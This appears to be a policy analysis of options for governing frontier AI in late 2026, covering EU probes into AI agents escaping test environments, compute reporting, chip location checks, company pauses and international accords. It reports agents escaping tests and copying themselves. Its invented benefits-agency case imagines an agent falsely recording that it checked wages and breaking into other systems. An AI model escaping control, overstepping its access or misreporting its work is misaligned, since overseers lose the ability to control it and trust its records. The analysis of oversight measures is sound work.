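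The first big test may come soon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December, though these could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies, which KultureGeek says arrived on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European organisations, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments.

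The Act is hard to apply here because it does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Another option, suggested by Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

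If the official's reading is right, the Commission can punish a developer after a model escapes but can't inspect the test environment beforehand. This gap is serious because a fine can't retrieve a model that has copied itself elsewhere, though the threat of a fine might still persuade companies to build better test environments. If a court rejected this reading, the Act would barely cover the incidents that most worried people in 2026. Legislators could settle the matter by narrowing the research exemption for the largest models, but this would put some ordinary experiments under supervision.

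### Chips and computing power

Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that governments can try to control the chips instead of the software. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. In December 2025, for example, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.

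Export controls can slow a rival's training, but on their own they do not make anyone's AI safer, because an American company with plenty of chips can still be careless. The controls also reduce chip companies' sales and give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually leave the United States with less influence. And a developer who can't buy chips may be able to rent them in a data centre abroad.

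*Compute reporting* requires developers to tell a government about large training runs. The EU already has a version of it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of knowing that a model will reach it. A regulator can check such reports with simple arithmetic:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

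A data centre with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, would reach the EU's threshold in about two weeks and California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. If an inspector knew how many chips a building held and how much electricity it used, the developer would struggle to hide a run much larger than the one it reported.

The developer could still split the work between several data centres. The count also covers little of what happens after training. A company could use the same chips to run thousands of AI agents on research into the next model, which might be more dangerous than the training run and would not count towards that model's total. Reporting takes little extra work for companies that already measure their computing closely, although they would worry about leaks.

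*Location checks* are meant to catch smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Only that chip can answer, because it holds a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 30 milliseconds to reply.

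A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because the network may be busy. The method also shows where a chip is, but not who is using it or what for. The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. Nvidia has developed software that could check a chip's location if customers agree to install it. Chinese officials summoned the company in 2025 over fears that its chips contained tracking devices or a hidden off switch. Hospitals and companies in friendly countries might have the same fear, and an actual off switch would be a tempting target for hackers.

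These measures do little about published weights, which anyone can run on a few chips. But over time, limiting chips would limit who can train and publish a stronger model or run very many copies.

### Company pauses

OpenAI, one of two leading companies that slowed themselves down in late 2026, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This improves technical control, but someone still has to give the order, and earlier in the year OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

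In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had, as a precaution, delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. The company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

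Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate depends on the forecasters' assumptions, and a different model might give a week.

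The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If six weeks of work stops someone from stealing the next model, the pause will have been worthwhile even if it postpones nothing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the work succeeded, because the company decides what to fix, judges its own results, and can resume training whenever it likes. A company under pressure from investors might also declare a pause when it wasn't ready to train anyway.

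A law could make pauses more reliable by setting conditions for starting and ending them. Amodei wants legislation to include measures to manage the pace of frontier development, along with risk assessments and independent evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Such a law would bind Anthropic and its domestic rivals but do little about developers abroad.

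### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

A red line forbids something outright, however carefully a company does it. Since 2 December 2026, a new red line in the EU's AI Act has banned systems for generating child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers software made for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has no reasonable and adequate safeguards.

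This ban took effect less than five months after legislators adopted it, while the oversight rules were delayed by 16 months. It targets a specific harm that hardly anyone defends in public, and developers can comply without giving up image generation. Developers who publish a model's weights are still subject to the ban, though what counts as a reasonable response to later misuse depends partly on how they released the model.

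Campaigners want red lines for much larger dangers. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. These could cover AI that copies itself without permission and AI that controls nuclear weapons. Less than a month before that deadline, governments have no such agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 100,000 people have since signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably.

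A ban on developing superintelligence would take effect before the danger exists, which is when it would help most if superintelligence turned out to be uncontrollable. But it would also do the most harm of any option here if superintelligence turned out to be safe, because people would lose whatever cures and wealth it might have brought. The ban would also be hard to define, because nobody can test whether a model is superintelligent before training it. Officials would need to forbid something they can measure, such as training runs above a certain size or research by AI agents without human approval. Any such rule would also block some harmless work, and developers would look for ways to get the same result without breaking it.

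The ban would have to cover at least the United States and China, and probably every country with enough chips. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but a government that believed its rival was cheating would be under great pressure to cheat too. The condition for lifting the ban is also vague. Scientists still disagree about how to measure safety, so a temporary ban might last for decades.

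### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 are meant to police themselves at four levels. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists these as internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and stop models from getting into other people's systems.

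On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date.

These deadlines are much sooner than any in the EU's high-risk rules, and the accord applies directly to the companies with the strongest American models. But it has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not provide for a common auditor or a single way of testing. Six auditors could therefore reach conclusions that can't be compared. The accord also binds only its signatories, so a new company could train a frontier model without any of these controls.

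Britain wants governments to agree on something broader. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
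- AI is a force for good, serving science and medicine and staying out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

The second and third could fairly easily become treaty obligations, because an outsider can see whether a company filed a report or admitted an inspector. The first is harder to turn into a rule, since the AI Security Institute knows of no method that makes a model consistently do what its developers intend. A strict version would forbid the models people already use, while a loose one might require only a stop button.

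Burnham hopes to secure agreement at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, during Britain's presidency. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has accepted that the world can't wait until the 2027 summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

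The G20 is a reasonable place to try this, because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. It also has a record of agreeing about AI in general terms. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition or rivalry in their passages on governing AI. That is encouraging, but governments may have agreed easily because the G20's 2019 AI principles were not binding. A compact with inspections would be much harder to get. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as AP reported.

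Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. As it stands, the bill does not cover the government's own services, so it would not apply to an attack like November's on the benefits system. The government has so far promised only to review whether to include those services.

### One benefits agent and two faults

An invented case shows which of these rules would help someone notice and stop an error. Early in 2027, a benefits agency in an EU country starts using an AI agent built on a commercial frontier model. Each working day the agent reassesses 2,000 claims and stops payments to people who earn too much. Ten officials approve its decisions. The system is high-risk under the AI Act because it can revoke benefits. But the agency started using it before December 2027 and does not change its design, so the Act's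 oversight rules will not fully apply until August 2030.

In spring, a payroll company changes the format of its records, and the agent starts reading some four-weekly wages as weekly ones. A cleaner who earns €400 every four weeks now seems to earn €400 a week. The mistake affects 3% of claims, so 60 people a day wrongly lose their benefits.

The ten officials have about two minutes for each case. They see a plausible wage and a tidy summary, and they approve it. The claimants find out when their money does not arrive, which could take a month. By then, about 1,200 people have lost their payments. An explanation that included the wage figure would let many of them spot the mistake immediately, but someone at the agency still has to notice that the complaints are similar.

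Random checks would be much faster. If officials compared 50 cases a day with the claimants' payslips, they would have a 78% chance of finding at least one wrong decision on the first day, and a 95% chance by the end of the second. Even when the AI Act's rules apply, they will require users to monitor a system according to the developer's instructions, so the agency would not have to make these checks unless the instructions included them.

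Once officials understand the fault, they need to stop the agent without making things worse. Managers will hesitate to switch it off if that freezes every payment. If existing claimants keep receiving their last correct amount, the agency can stop the agent in minutes and work through the backlog later. The agency would still need 15 caseworkers to assess 300 new claims a day at 20 minutes each, and it might no longer employ them. The agent's logs would help officials find everyone it had wrongly cut off.

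A different fault could appear after the developer updates the model. The agent might start to write in its files that it has confirmed people's wages with their employers when it has not. The officials would see a complete file, so they would be even less likely to object.

| Rule | Misread wages | Invented checks |
|---|---|---|
| An official approves every decision | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
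| Officials check random cases against outside evidence | Probably finds it within two days | Finds it if they contact employers |
| Claimants can get an explanation and a human review | Finds it, perhaps a month late | Finds it only if the decision was also wrong |
| The agency keeps logs | Show who lost money | Show that the agent never contacted employers |
| An outside auditor tests the model | Very unlikely to find it, because the fault is in how the agency uses its data | Could find it before the update |
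| The developer reports incidents | Unlikely to help | Could warn the agency if another customer has seen the problem |
| Governments control chips or ban superintelligence | No help | No help |

A rule requiring human approval works poorly against both faults unless the approvers have independent evidence. Rules for developers help only when the fault is in the model. But if the agent used the agency's passwords to break into another organisation's computers, the developer's monitoring and shutdown system might matter more than anything the ten officials could do.

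### Comparing the options

The options also differ in how easily a government can reverse them, whether they cover open-weight models, and how much they depend on other countries.

| Option | Can a government reverse it? | Does it cover open-weight models? | Does it need international agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight by users | Yes, by amending the law | Yes, in high-risk uses | No |
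| Manual fallback | Yes, but rebuilding lost skills takes years | Yes, whichever model fails | No |
| Right to human review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety cases, audits and licences | Yes, though companies with licences may defend them | Only before publication | Not to begin with, but developers may move |
| Chip export controls | Partly, since a rival's new chip industry would remain | Only by limiting training and large-scale use | Yes, among a few supplier countries |
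| Compute reporting and location checks | Yes | Only during training or large-scale use | Partly, because chips and data centres are in many countries |
| Company pauses | The company can end them at any time | They can delay publication | No, but rivals may carry on |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes, if governments can agree on when to lift it | Only if it stops development before publication | Yes, including the United States and China |
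| Manchester Compact | Probably, if it is non-binding like earlier G20 principles | Depends on its terms | Yes |

Rules for users have an advantage with open-weight models because a regulator can find a hospital or benefits agency that uses a model even when nobody can withdraw the model itself. The AI Act exempts some free and open-source software, but not for high-risk uses, and an organisation that turns a general model into a high-risk system can take on the developer's duties. A criminal who runs the same model at home will ignore these rules, so governments have to rely on the developer's testing before publication and on how well hospitals and banks have protected themselves.

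A country can require fallbacks, appeals and random checks on its own, and can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Slowing frontier AI alone would be much harder for any country except the United States, whose companies make most of the strongest models and design most of the chips. For now the US government relies on the accord. Its first requirement that outsiders will be able to check is that all six companies hire an auditor by 31 December.
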